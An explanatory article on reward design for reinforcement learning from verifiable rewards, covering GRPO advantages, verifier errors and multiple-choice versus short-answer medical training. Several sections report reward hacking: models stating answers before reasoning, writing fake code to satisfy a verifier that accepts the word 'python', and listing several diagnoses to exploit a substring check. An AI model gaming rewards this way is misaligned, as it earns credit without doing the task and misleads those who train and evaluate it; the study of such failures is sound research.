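# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards: reward design for multiple-choice, short-answer and ranked-list tasks

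## How a checkable answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a response, the program compares the final answer with a known correct one, and training makes responses with correct answers more likely. Researchers first applied the method to mathematics and programming, because numbers are easy to compare and code can be run against tests. It has since spread to medicine, science and open-ended writing, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies. The same medical question can often be written so that the model picks an option, writes a short answer or ranks a list of candidates. The format determines what the program can check and how a model might earn reward without learning any more medicine.

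The name dates from November 2024, when *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used it for the last stage of an openly published training recipe. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method famous. DeepSeek's model had no other training after its general pretraining, and its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

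### One question in three formats

An invented exam question reads: "A 30-year-old woman has lost weight and complains of palpitations. Her eyes bulge and her thyroid gland is evenly enlarged. What is the most likely diagnosis?" The answer key reads "Graves disease", an autoimmune condition that makes the thyroid overactive.

Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, wrote prompts to present such a question in all three formats and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on each. In the multiple-choice format, the model is given the options and must put its final answer in a box (a typesetting command that frames text), starting with the option's letter. In the short-answer format, it is not given the options and must put the answer itself in the box. In the ranked-list format, it must write all possible answers on numbered lines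 under a fixed heading, most likely first, with no explanation on any line.

| | Multiple choice | Short answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sees | The question and its options | The question | The question |
| Example of a final answer | B. Graves disease | Graves disease | 1. Toxic goiter; 2. Graves disease; 3. Thyroiditis |
| What the program reads | The letter in the box | The text in the box | Each numbered line |
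| What it checks | Is the letter the same as the key's? | Does the key's text occur in the answer? | Does the key's text occur in any line? |
| Reward for the example | 1 | 1 | 1 if any position will do, 1/2 if the reward depends on rank |

### From responses to rewards

A training step begins with the model answering the same prompt several times. The model picks each word partly at random, so the responses differ, and some may reach Graves disease while others give a different answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues sampled 8 responses per question. DeepSeek sampled 16 for each of 32 questions, or 512 responses per step.

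Each response contains reasoning followed by a final answer. A program called the extractor finds the final answer and discards the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method can shift a model's score on one mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. Because the extractor discards the reasoning, a response that reaches the answer "Graves disease" through a bad argument gets the same reward as one that reaches it through a good argument.

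The verifier decides whether the extracted answer is correct. A rule-based verifier compares strings or numbers. A model-based verifier is a second language model that compares the answer with the key, and researchers usually call it a judge when it is a general model working from a prompt. A rule is enough to check a multiple-choice letter. Short answers are harder to check, because "Graves' disease" and "autoimmune hyperthyroidism of the Graves type" should both pass, but a simple string comparison may reject both. The verifier's decision becomes a numerical reward, most simply 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

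### From rewards to an update

Suppose that 2 of the 8 responses to the thyroid question are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around the mean, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind both DeepSeek-R1 and the medical experiments, turns each reward into an advantage:

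advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every word in a response shares that response's advantage, so the update makes every word of the two correct responses somewhat more likely and every word of the six wrong ones somewhat less likely. A limit on how far any probability can move keeps each update small. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, often the one that training started from. DeepSeek set this penalty low, and the medical experiments omitted it.

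A response's advantage depends on how the other responses in its group score. If only 1 response in 8 is correct, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If 7 are correct, each gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. A rare success therefore changes the model much more than a routine one. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards makes no difference, because the calculation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which produces the same advantages as 1 and 0.

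Lambert and colleagues had used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO, which first appeared in DeepSeek's work on mathematics in 2024, uses the group's mean instead, so it doesn't need that network. Not everyone divides by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division favors questions on which the responses hardly vary, and describes a proposal to drop it. Without the division, however, hard questions with a few correct responses count for less. The sum of the advantages' absolute values is a rough measure of a group's weight. By this measure, a group with 1 correct response in 8 has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group when the division is used, and 44% when it is dropped.

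If all 8 responses are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the model learns nothing from the verdicts on that question, however much computing time the responses took. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Train Less, Learn More* that more than 35% of questions were in this state in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *DAPO* samples extra questions and discards the groups that are all correct or all wrong until the batch is full of mixed ones. When its developers added this step, the last of several changes, their model's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50 points.

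How often all the responses in a group get the same reward depends on how hard the question is for the model. If each response has a 5% chance of being correct, all 8 will fail 66% of the time (0.95 to the power of 8). At 25%, they will all fail only 10% of the time. Changing the answer format to multiple choice with four options can raise the chance from 5% to 25%, since a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

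### Rewards for being correct and rewards for layout

So far, "reward" has meant the correctness reward, which depends only on the final answer. Many systems add a format reward, which depends only on layout. DeepSeek asked its model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and gave a format reward for using the reasoning tags. These tags mark where the reasoning starts and stops, which makes it easier for people to inspect. Without a fixed place for the final answer, the extractor may find nothing, and a correct response then gets a reward of zero. In the medical experiments, the format reward is 1 if the response starts with the opening reasoning tag and contains exactly one pair of reasoning tags, and 0 otherwise.

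DeepSeek and Taveekitworachai and colleagues gave the layout and correctness rewards equal weight. A function in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards*, part of a training library, gives layout 10% and correctness 90% by default. Under GRPO, how much this choice matters depends on the group. If all 8 answers in a group are wrong and 4 of the responses have the right tags, the tagged responses score 0.5 and the others 0 with equal weights, or 0.1 and 0 with NVIDIA's weights. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The layout reward therefore gives this group a training signal it would otherwise lack, but only about layout. The weights do matter in a group with both right and wrong answers. With equal weights, a correct answer without tags earns as much as a wrong answer with them, which is presumably undesirable.

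Once every response carries the tags, the format reward is the same for all of them and cancels out. That may be why removing it had so little effect in the medical experiments. The model trained on multiple choice scored 39.34% on multiple-choice questions with the format reward and 39.56% without it, a difference too small to be meaningful.

### Imitation and learned reward models

RLVR is usually compared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce supplied responses word for word. To get responses for their SFT models, Taveekitworachai and colleagues had a larger model answer the training questions, with up to 20 retries when a judge found the answer wrong, and kept only the correct responses. This left between 9,416 and 16,591 examples, depending on the format. RLVR needs only the questions and the answer key, because it trains the model on its own attempts.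 However, it can reinforce a correct response only after the model has produced one, whereas SFT can train the model on a response it would never have produced itself.

DeepSeek skipped SFT in its first experiment because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. The resulting model reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the company brought SFT back for DeepSeek-R1.

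Before RLVR, reinforcement learning for language models mostly relied on learned reward models. Developers collect human judgments of responses, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists the drawbacks: the judgments are expensive, the extra model adds to the cost of training, and it tends to reward superficial features of a text. DeepSeek used learned reward models for general helpfulness but not for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward on grade-school mathematics, and got better results with the verifiable reward alone. A judge is also a learned model and shares the weaknesses of one, but unlike a reward model, it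 has an answer key to compare responses against.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier makes two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects, such as "Basedow disease" when the key is "Graves disease", another name for the same condition. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. For example, a verifier that accepts any answer containing the key's text would accept "anything but Graves disease".

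Suppose again that 2 of 8 responses are correct, but the verifier also accepts a wrong one. All three get an advantage of +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong response as strongly as the two correct ones. If the verifier instead rejects one of the correct responses, the other correct response gets +2.65, and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong responses.

Random verifier errors do limited damage. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, correct answers earn an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap that drives learning shrinks from 1 to 0.6. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors mostly slow training as long as this gap stays above zero. If it falls to zero or below, further training achieves nothing or makes the model worse. For the same gap, false positives tended to hurt more than false negatives.

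Real verifiers, however, tend to err in consistent ways that a model can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by building faults into a verifier for decimal sums, a task where they could always compute the true answer. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common notation, the models stopped using that notation and reached about the same accuracy as with a sound verifier, but later. Accepting near misses did more harm, because by about step 50 almost every response earned the reward and learning stalled. The worst case was a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and finished at 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% with a sound verifier. The experiments used models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on a single arithmetic task, so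 the exact figures may not carry over, but the mechanism doesn't depend on arithmetic. A low initial error rate doesn't rule it out either, because training makes the fault more frequent.

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. It can arise without planning by the model if some unintended responses turn up during sampling and score above their group's average. For example, the reward for Taveekitworachai and colleagues' short-answer model checked whether the key's text occurred anywhere in the box, so a box containing "Graves disease, toxic goiter, thyroiditis" earned full marks, and the model began putting several answers in the box. A judge instructed to reject such answers then scored the model at 25.22% on short-answer questions, down from 43.19% before training.

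## Multiple-choice questions: guessing, and what the wrong options do

Although multiple-choice answers are the easiest to check, developers disagree about whether to train on them. Moonshot AI left multiple-choice and true/false questions out of the reinforcement learning for its model *Kimi k1.5* (2025), because a model can reach the right option through wrong reasoning. It also had a model guess the answers to the other questions without reasoning, and discarded any that the model got right within 8 tries. ByteDance rewrote multiple-choice questions as short-answer or fill-in-the-blank questions for *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) to rule out guessing.

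Both companies had plenty of mathematics problems to train on instead. Medicine has few such problems but many multiple-choice exam questions, and two research groups trained on those. Experiments for *GLM-4.5* (2025), a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, give some support for doing this outside medicine. Training on a small set of expert-verified multiple-choice science questions worked better than training on a larger mix of uneven quality. However, the test was also multiple choice, and the experiment changed both the quality and the format of the training questions.

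### Training on medical exams

Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (*Med-RLVR*, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. A response earned 1 for the correct letter, 0 for a wrong letter and −1 for an invalid layout. On MedQA's test questions, the model did about as well as a copy trained by supervised fine-tuning. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options, it scored about 8 points higher than the copy. However, the copy had learned to write only the answer, so part of the difference may come from the other model reasoning before it answered.

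Partway through training, the model began to skip its reasoning. It opened the reasoning section with a sentence such as "The correct answer is C" and then added a short justification. Later it put its reasoning before the opening tag, which broke the layout rules. By the end it was reasoning briefly in the right place, but some responses still stated the answer first. When Zhang and colleagues tried penalizing early answers, the model revealed the answer early in other wordings. When they penalized wrong answers, early answers became more common and accuracy fell slightly. A 7-billion-parameter model behaved similarly.

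They call this reward hacking and suspect it happens because the prompt already contains the possible answers. Stating C first earns the same reward as reasoning toward C. If the reasoning doesn't change which letter the model picks, the correctness reward does nothing to preserve the reasoning. The penalty for drifting from the original model, which this training applied to each word, may also have favored short responses.

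*Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used larger models and a simpler reward of 1 for the correct letter in a box and 0 for anything else. The team used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 19,178 questions from MedQA and from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exams, and named the resulting models AlphaMed. The smaller model's score on MedQA rose from 58.7% to 76.2%. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the six tests, which was not used in training, the smaller model rose from 13.0% to 22.1% and the larger one from 21.3% to 32.6%. The smaller AlphaMed also beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on all six tests, even though HuatuoGPT-o1 had been trained on reasoning examples from GPT-4o. AlphaMed had no such examples but still learned to work through questions in numbered steps.

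A rule that accepts only the option letter gives no reward to a response that boxes "Graves disease" instead of "B". The reward in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, gives half credit in that case. Under GRPO, half credit doesn't always reinforce the response. In a group with four correct letters, one half-credit answer and three wrong answers, the mean reward is 0.56, so the half-credit answer gets an advantage of −0.13. If the other seven answers are wrong, it gets +2.65, the same as a fully correct answer would get.

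Liu and colleagues also found that some questions taught the model much more than others. In smaller experiments, they trained it on PubMedQA yes/no questions, which a program had generated from research abstracts. The reward leveled off after about 20 steps, and the share of groups with both right and wrong answers fell quickly. Doubling the number of questions from 1,200 to 2,400 raised the average score from 58.96% to 59.88% with MedQA questions, but left it almost unchanged with PubMedQA questions (55.71% and 55.58%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to uninformative questions, but it could also be because yes/no questions have very few wrong answers. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

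All six of AlphaMed's tests use a fixed set of possible answers, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain comes from better diagnosis and how much from better choosing among options. Moonshot and ByteDance avoided the format because of this worry.

### How flawed reasoning earns a reward

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, put that worry into a formula. They call a reward spurious if the model picks the correct option after flawed reasoning. The probability of a spurious reward is the share of responses with flawed reasoning, multiplied by the chance that such a response still ends on the correct option. They model that chance as:

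(1 − λ)s + λ/n

The number of options is n. The weight λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, is how much of the choice is random guessing, so luck contributes λ/n. The rest of the choice, 1 − λ, follows some systematic preference, and s is the probability that this preference favors the correct option even though the reasoning is flawed. s depends on the wrong options, or distractors. If they are obviously wrong, a model can find the correct option by elimination, and s is high. If they match mistakes the model is inclined to make, flawed reasoning tends to lead to one of them, and s is low.

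Suppose 60% of a model's responses contain flawed reasoning, λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6. With four options, a flawed response is correct 0.30 + 0.125 = 42.5% of the time, so 25.5% of all responses earn a spurious reward. Using ten options with the same s lowers this to 21%. Keeping four options but improving the distractors until s is 0.2 lowers it to 13.5%. These inputs are invented, and some other values would make the number of options matter more.

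Guo and colleagues didn't estimate λ or s, but they did measure spurious rewards. DeepSeek-V3.1 assessed the answer and the reasoning in sampled responses, and people checked its verdicts. The rate of spurious rewards was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. Luck explains only part of this difference, because adding options changes s as well as n. Any new option may be the one that the model finds hard to reject.

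### Does lucky guessing teach bad reasoning?

Suppose a model has no idea of the answer and guesses in all 8 responses. At least one guess is correct 90% of the time with four options, and 57% of the time with ten (1 − 0.9^8). Moonshot's filter would therefore throw out most four-option questions through lucky guesses alone. A short-answer version of the question would probably teach this model nothing, but on the multiple-choice version the lucky responses get a positive advantage, and training reinforces whatever reasoning they contain.

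Rewarding lucky guesses is probably less harmful than it sounds. The argument for this rests only on how GRPO computes advantages, not on anything from Guo and colleagues. A pure guess is independent of the reasoning before it. If eight responses guess on a four-option question, four after sensible reasoning and four after nonsense, each has a 25% chance of being correct. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so each response has an expected advantage of zero. One question may reinforce the nonsense, but the next is as likely to discourage it, so the effects on reasoning should mostly cancel over thousands of questions. The remaining noise slows training, as random verifier errors do.

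Rewards for eliminating weak distractors add up across questions instead of cancelling. Suppose the wrong options for the thyroid question are appendicitis, a broken wrist and a stomach ulcer. A model can pick Graves disease because it's the only option that involves the thyroid, without considering the other symptoms. This works every time, so it earns at least as much reward as careful diagnosis, and more if careful diagnosis sometimes goes wrong. It works again on the next question with weak distractors, and the updates push in the same direction. If this is right, a given amount of spurious reward does more damage when it comes from s than when it comes from λ/n. Elimination takes some medical knowledge, and doctors use it too, but it's of little use to a model when nobody supplies the options.

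The cancellation is imperfect because a short training run may not have enough questions for it, and a model that sees the same question in several passes can memorize the letter. The argument also doesn't establish how often models guess, and there are signs that their errors are far from random. Before training AlphaMed, Liu and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama answer every MedMCQA question five times. All five answers were wrong on 32% of the questions. Even a model that guessed on every question would fail all five times on only 24% of them (0.75^5), and Llama's answers were correct more than half the time overall. Some failures may be responses without a readable answer, but Llama probably also consistently favored a wrong option on many questions.

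A more serious limit is that the argument holds only when there is an answer key. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, studied a method that has none and rewards each response for agreeing with the group's most common answer. They tested it on the same competition mathematics problems in two forms. Accuracy rose steadily with open answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed. Wrong open answers usually differ, so even when the most common answer is wrong, few responses match it. With four options there are only three wrong answers, so wrong responses often agree on the most common answer and earn the reward, which makes them more common in the next round.

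### Two options or ten

According to the formula, adding options or improving the distractors should reduce spurious rewards. Guo and colleagues tested both on MMLU-Pro. They kept only questions with ten options, using 8,004 for training and 1,413 for testing. They made versions with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 options by keeping the correct answer and drawing distractors at random. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version and tested every trained model on every version. The table gives accuracy in percent on the smallest and largest option counts.

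| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen, 2-option test | Qwen, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 | 77.61 | 46.66 |
| 4 | 79.95 | 56.19 | 72.15 | 48.57 |
| 6 | 79.57 | 57.87 | 71.17 | 49.68 |
| 8 | 76.76 | 58.17 | 67.68 | 48.37 |
| 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 | 68.68 | 50.07 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the effect of the number of options, and that matching the number in training and testing matters more. The table supports the second claim well. Llama did best on each of the five tests when it had trained on the same number of options as the test used, and Qwen came close to the same pattern. On the two-option test, Qwen scored about 9 points lower after training on ten options than after training on two.

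Part of the mismatch comes from a bias toward certain letters. When Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the ten letters, both models still favored A and B after training on two options, but their choices were close to even after training on ten. A model biased toward A and B will lose points on a ten-option test however well it reasons.

The first claim needs more care, because the number of options seems to matter little from four upward, although two were too few for Llama. On the ten-option test, training on ten options beat training on two by 6.2 points for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen. Averaged over all five tests, Llama scored 63.1% after two-option training and between 65.5% and 66.1% after training on more options. Qwen's averages ranged from 57.2% to 59.2% without a clear trend. With 1,413 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.3 points,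 so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, also did worse when the training and test questions had different numbers of options, but its gains from ten-option training carried over better. Training on two options raised its two-option score by 4.3 points and its ten-option score by only 0.3. Training on ten options raised those scores by 1.9 and 5.3 points, respectively.

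If a developer has questions with too few options, a model can write more. Guo and colleagues cut questions to two options, then had the model being trained write enough new ones to bring the total back to ten. Qwen then scored 50.71% on the ten-option test, about the same as with the original ten options. Llama scored 56.12%, recovering roughly 60% of what it had lost. Using much larger models to write the options hardly improved the results. If the developer doesn't know how many options the model will face, training on equal parts of all five versions is a sensible default, since it gave averages within half a point of the best single version.

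### Weak and strong distractors

For the second experiment, Guo and colleagues measured how tempting each distractor is. They had the model they would later train answer each ten-option question 8 times. A distractor's strength is its share of the model's wrong answers to that question. If the model gives five wrong answers and three of them are option D, then D has a strength of 0.6. The researchers then cut every question to the correct option and one distractor, which was the weakest, a random one or the strongest. All the scores below come from the ten-option test.

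| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and weakest distractor | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Correct answer and random distractor | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Correct answer and strongest distractor | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| Correct answer and all nine distractors | 58.61% | 50.07% |

Weak distractors clearly hurt performance, which was 3.1 points lower for Llama and 6.8 points lower for Qwen than with random distractors. The strongest distractors beat random ones by only 0.8 and 0.3 points, differences that could easily be due to chance. When Guo and colleagues used another model to pick the strongest distractor, the results were usually slightly worse than with random ones. They describe distractors matched to the model itself as the most effective, but these differences are too small to establish that.

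The way strength is measured may be part of the reason. Eight answers can't cover all nine distractors, so every question has at least one distractor with a strength of zero, and the "weakest" is always one the model never chose. On the easiest questions, which the model gets right all eight times, every distractor has a strength of zero, so the strong and random versions are the same in quality.

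The reason weak distractors hurt is also less certain than the formula suggests. During training with them, the model quickly began answering a larger share of questions correctly every time, and its responses became shorter. This would fit a model that was learning to eliminate the bad option and stop there. However, a group of responses that are all correct gives no training signal, so the model may have had less to learn from. AlphaMed's experiment with PubMedQA followed a similar course. Developers should avoid weak distractors under either explanation, but only the first means that weak distractors teach the model bad habits.

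Guo and colleagues say that strong distractors make training effective even with two options. That may be so, but the table's last row shows that ten-option training still did better, by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.1 for Qwen. Some of this gap must come from format, since only the ten-option training matched the test. Testing the same models on two-option questions would have helped to show how much. Ten-option questions also always include the strongest distractor, whereas two-option questions with a distractor drawn at random from the nine include it only 11% of the time. The experiment on option counts therefore also varied distractor strength, so its results can't show that count matters little by itself.

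### Iterative Distractor Curation

Guo and colleagues used these results to design a procedure for replacing weak distractors, which they call Iterative Distractor Curation. It leaves the question and the correct answer as they are and works through the wrong options as follows:

1. The model that is about to be trained answers the question several times, giving only a letter. Distractors that it chooses at least once stay in a pool, and the others drop out.
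2. If the pool is too small (a four-option question needs three distractors), a second model writes new candidates. Another prompt checks that no candidate means the same as the correct answer. The first model then answers the question with the candidates included, and those that attract at least one wrong answer join the pool.
3. Once the pool is full, the second model writes one new candidate at a time. It replaces the weakest distractor if it turns out to be stronger.
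4. After seven rounds, the procedure picks the version with the most working distractors. If several versions tie, it takes the one that the model answers correctly least often. Original distractors fill any places still empty.

In one example, a man who had a heart attack five days ago now feels dizzy. Blood in the artery to his lungs contains more oxygen than it should, and the question asks what a doctor would hear through a stethoscope. The correct answer is a harsh murmur at the lower left edge of the breastbone, which fits a hole between the two lower chambers of the heart. The model had picked this option every time. The procedure eventually added "soft, blowing systolic murmur heard best at the apex", which fits a leaking mitral valve. A heart attack can also cause this leak, so the model now has to use the oxygen measurement to tell the two apart. The model that wrote the distractors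 misunderstood the case and attributed the correct murmur to a leaking valve. This did no harm, because the procedure chooses distractors that attract wrong answers and ignores the writer's explanation.

Guo and colleagues applied the procedure to MedQA's training questions and tested the resulting models on five medical exams. Qwen's average rose from 39.39% before any reinforcement learning to 42.62%, and Llama's from 48.63% to 51.90%. Their summary reports these gains of about 3 points, but ordinary training on the original questions had already raised the averages to 40.89% and 49.45%, so the new distractors added 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The new distractors still gave higher averages than three ways of converting the same questions to open form. On MedXpertQA, Llama scored 19.3% with the new distractors and 16.3% with the originals. In a separate check on MedQA questions,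 spurious rewards fell from 26.0% to 11.0%.

Guo and colleagues repeated the training three times to see how stable the gains were, and the averages with new distractors varied by only about a quarter of a point. The comparison figures, 39.33% and 48.59%, are puzzling. They are labeled as ordinary training, but they are almost identical to the models' scores before training and lower than the earlier results for ordinary training. The repeated runs probably confirm the 3-point gain over the starting models. They don't establish the smaller gain over ordinary training, although it is several times larger than the variation between runs.

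The procedure took about an hour and a half on eight processors, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training itself. It also doesn't need a stronger model. When Qwen and Llama wrote their own distractors, they averaged 42.39% and 52.49%, about as good as with distractors from a model with 32 billion parameters. On law questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 71.05% with the new distractors and 68.32% with the originals, averaged over three runs. The test had only about a hundred questions, so the difference is roughly three answers.

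Selecting for tempting distractors risks picking options that are correct. In a sample of 5,000 questions, the check for equivalent meanings found that 4.4% of the questions had candidates that matched the correct answer, such as "thiamine" where the key was "vitamin B1". There were 652 such candidates in total. If one got through, the model would lose reward for choosing a correct answer. The check's prompt allows a verdict of "equivalent" only if the two texts are completely identical in meaning. An option that differs slightly from the key but that a doctor would also accept can therefore pass as a distractor, and the procedure is likely to keep it because the model tends to choose it.

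## Short answers: deciding what counts as a match

A short-answer question gives the model no options to eliminate and little chance of a lucky guess. However, the verifier has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing as the reference answer, and simple text rules are bad at this.

### One key, five answers

Suppose the key is "myocardial infarction", the medical term for a heart attack, and the case describes damage to the lower (inferior) wall of the heart. The table scores five answers under the common rules:

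- **Exact match** gives 1 if the answer and the key are identical after a program has removed differences in capitals and punctuation.
- **Substring match** gives 1 if the key occurs anywhere in the answer.
- **Jaccard similarity** is the number of words that the two texts share, divided by the number of different words in the two texts together.
- **F1** is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both texts. ROUGE-L, a score designed for summaries, also requires the shared words to be in the same order. It equals F1 for all five answers.

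The judge in the last column is an ideal one that rejects any answer that doesn't commit to a single diagnosis.

| Answer | Exact match | Substring | Jaccard | F1 and ROUGE-L | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Acute myocardial infarction of the inferior wall | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Myocardial infarction, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
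| Cerebral infarction (a stroke) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |

An overlap score needs a threshold before it can give a verdict. With thresholds of 0.3 for Jaccard and 0.4 for ROUGE-L, the rules make these errors:

| Rule | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Heart attack; the longer phrase | None |
| Substring | Heart attack | The list of three |
| Jaccard above 0.3 | Heart attack; the longer phrase | The list of three; cerebral infarction |
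| ROUGE-L above 0.4 | Heart attack | The list of three; cerebral infarction |

Changing the threshold wouldn't fix the overlap scores, because the correct longer phrase scores lower than both wrong answers. Using the raw score as the reward doesn't help either. If these five answers form a GRPO group with Jaccard rewards, only the exact answer gets a positive advantage (+1.85). The correct synonym, "heart attack", gets −1.19 and the wrong diagnosis, "cerebral infarction", gets −0.17, so training discourages the synonym about seven times as strongly. With the substring rule, the list of three gets +0.82, the same as the exact answer.

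In practice, rule-based verifiers also reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a comparison of verifiers in which rule-based ones accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct.

### Med-U1: a different rule for each answer type

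Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-U1*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on medical questions with three types of answer. The reward has up to three parts. The layout reward is +1 if the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags, and −1 otherwise. If the layout is right, a correctness reward of +1 or −1 follows. An optional third part rewards the model for reasoning at a length the user has asked for:

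length reward = 1 − |actual length − target length| / α, limited to between −1 and 1

The constant α sets how quickly the reward falls. If α is 1,000 tokens (word pieces), a response that misses its target by 300 tokens gets 0.7. If the three parts have equal weight, a wrong answer cannot earn more than a correct one with the same layout. A correct answer of the worst length earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a wrong answer of the ideal length earns 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

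The test for correctness depends on the answer type:

- **Option letter:** the letter must be the same as the key's.
- **Number:** the value must satisfy lower limit ≤ answer ≤ upper limit. Dates and durations such as "17 weeks" must match the key character by character.
- **Text:** (ROUGE-L + exact-match score) / 2 must exceed 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Zhang and colleagues first tried to grade text answers with BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation. It failed on a question whose key was a full sentence saying that a fetus at term weighs about six times as much as the placenta. The model answered "6:01", which they considered correct, but BLEU scored it 0.01. Exact match, the usual rule, would give it zero. The answer would be much easier to grade with any rule if the key were just "6:1".

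The table gives the results in percent, with the option scores averaged over three tests.

| Model | Options | Numbers | Text, ROUGE-L | Text, exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 27.01 | 15.41 | 17.22 | 52.87 |
| 3B, supervised fine-tuning | 26.33 | 33.90 | 32.42 | 45.55 |
| 3B, Med-U1 | 31.48 | 39.07 | 39.69 | 69.80 |
| 7B before training | 28.76 | 22.66 | 19.98 | 60.56 |
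| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 32.89 | 43.34 | 25.32 | 63.44 |
| 7B, Med-U1 | 37.77 | 57.55 | 39.19 | 73.06 |

The gain on numbers is the most convincing, because a range is a reasonable test of a medical calculation. The text scores are harder to interpret. An exact match has a ROUGE-L of 100, so the average ROUGE-L can't be lower than the percentage of exact matches. Here it is much lower, so the "exact-match score" must measure something looser, and Zhang and colleagues do describe it as a continuous score of matching words. If it were all-or-nothing, averaging it with ROUGE-L would be pointless, since the average of the two could exceed 50 only for an exact match.

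Zhang and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with each text score alone. With ROUGE-L alone, it reached 40.32 on ROUGE-L and 61.46 on the exact-match score. With the exact-match score alone, it reached 24.06 on ROUGE-L and 61.75 on the exact-match score, where the model trained on the average of both reached 69.80. They think the model trained on the exact-match score alone had overfitted to a few short keys. However, the threshold was 40 for ROUGE-L, 70 for the exact-match score and 50 for the average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of score.

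A bigger problem is that the text results use the same kind of scores as the reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high exact-match scores mainly to the layout reward, which taught the model to put a precise answer inside the tags. That is useful, but a model can learn to do it without getting better at medicine, and these scores can't distinguish one improvement from the other.

### A reward for naming several diagnoses

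The substring reward of Taveekitworachai and colleagues led their short-answer model to put several diagnoses in one box, like the list of three above. Suppose the model's first choice is correct 40% of the time, and one of its top three choices is correct 60% of the time. Boxing one answer gives an average reward of 0.4, and boxing all three gives 0.6, because wrong answers don't reduce the reward. Responses that list several candidates will therefore tend to score above their group's average, and training will make them more common.

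The table compares scores on short-answer questions before and after training:

| | Judged score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.19% | 7.90% |
| After training on short answers | 25.22% | 1.04% |
| After training on multiple choice | 46.33% | 9.96% |

The judged score counts answers that a judge accepts as equivalent to the key, and the strict score counts only exact matches. The paper says that the short-answer model "improves but still lags behind" the one trained on multiple choice, but both scores fell on short answers. The sentence may refer to multiple-choice questions, on which the short-answer model improved from 13.43% to 36.80%.

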